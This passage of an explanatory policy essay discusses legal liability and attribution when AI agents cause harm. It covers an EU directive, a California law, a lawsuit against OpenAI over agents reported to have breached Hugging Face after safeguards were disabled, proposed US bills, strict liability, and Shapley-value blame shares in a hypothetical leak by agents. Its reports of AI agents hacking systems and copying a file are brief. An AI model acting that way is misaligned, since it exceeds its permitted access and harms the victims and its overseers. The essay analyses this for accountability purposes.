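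The directive would probably do little for victims of the leaked file. Only individuals can claim under it, so the company couldn't. It covers destroyed or corrupted data, but the executors only copied the file. It also applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not to businesses that only use AI agents. But Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that a business may count as an agent's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent and puts it back on the market.

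Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so companies can still argue about which agents did what and who else was to blame.

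The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on this law when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and is responsible as both developer and deployer of the agents. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that the complaint also criticises human decisions, such as turning off safeguards and supervising the tests poorly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

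The group may have trouble showing that it was entitled to sue, because it doesn't claim that the agents hacked its own systems. It says that the attack forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group's founder decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't. Even a public attack with a known operator may therefore never lead to a ruling on how much the operator owes its victim.

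Members of Congress have proposed several relevant laws:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced on 1 October 2026, could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).
- A House bill would make companies report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model itself, as Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* explains. This could make replays possible after an attack.
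- Another House bill would have the government's standards agency develop ways to identify agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Courts have had little chance to settle how existing law applies. The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that legal experts expect liability to be clear where executives understood the risks their models posed, but less certain where a law depends on human intent or knowledge.

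### Would strict liability make attribution unnecessary?

Legislators could make deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, strictly liable for the harm their agents do. Victims would then need to show only that a deployer's agents had caused the harm, not which ones or why. In the Hugging Face attack, knowing that OpenAI ran all 700 agents would be enough. A deployer also couldn't avoid liability by spreading an act over interchangeable agents, because it would have to pay whichever agent acted.

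Strict liability would also cover harm that careful companies can't prevent. Under negligence law, a victim generally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether this standard is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. If it isn't, victims may bear losses from a technology that others profit from.

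The deployer would still need evidence about causes to know that it should repair R and not E1, though it wouldn't need to calculate their shares of the blame.

Shares matter more when companies divide the cost. Suppose the leak costs customers $120,000, and the company pays them in full before asking R's supplier to contribute. If an absent R does nothing, its Shapley share is 5/12, or $50,000. If an absent agent would have raised the alarm, R's share is 1/4, or $30,000. If R would have forwarded the instruction as usual, its share is zero. The companies would therefore be arguing over at most $50,000, so a $60,000 investigation wouldn't be worth it for this purpose alone. They could avoid the argument by fixing the supplier's share in their contract.

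Contracts may not divide costs fairly, though. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A small deployer could have to pay for a flaw in a model it cannot inspect or repair, while the developer, which could repair the flaw, would have less reason to. Evidence that separates the model's faults from the deployer's would help if the law let deployers recover costs despite such terms. The *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate Judiciary Committee bill, has separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability and unconscionable limits on liability.

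Strict liability also requires some attribution when agents from several organisations take part in an attack. If R belongs to a supplier and the executors belong to another company, victims need to know whose agents contributed. The law could let victims recover the full amount from any one of those organisations, which could then seek contributions from the others. Victims would not have to calculate each organisation's share, but the organisations would still have to agree on the shares.

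Victims could therefore rely on strict liability instead of most fine-grained attribution, as long as they can find a deployer that is able to pay. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them, much as medieval English law distinguished owned dogs from wolves. Strict liability works for dangerous systems only if they have owners. The Washington panel discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents. This could compensate victims even if a deployer went bankrupt, but nobody would buy insurance for an agent they won't admit to running.
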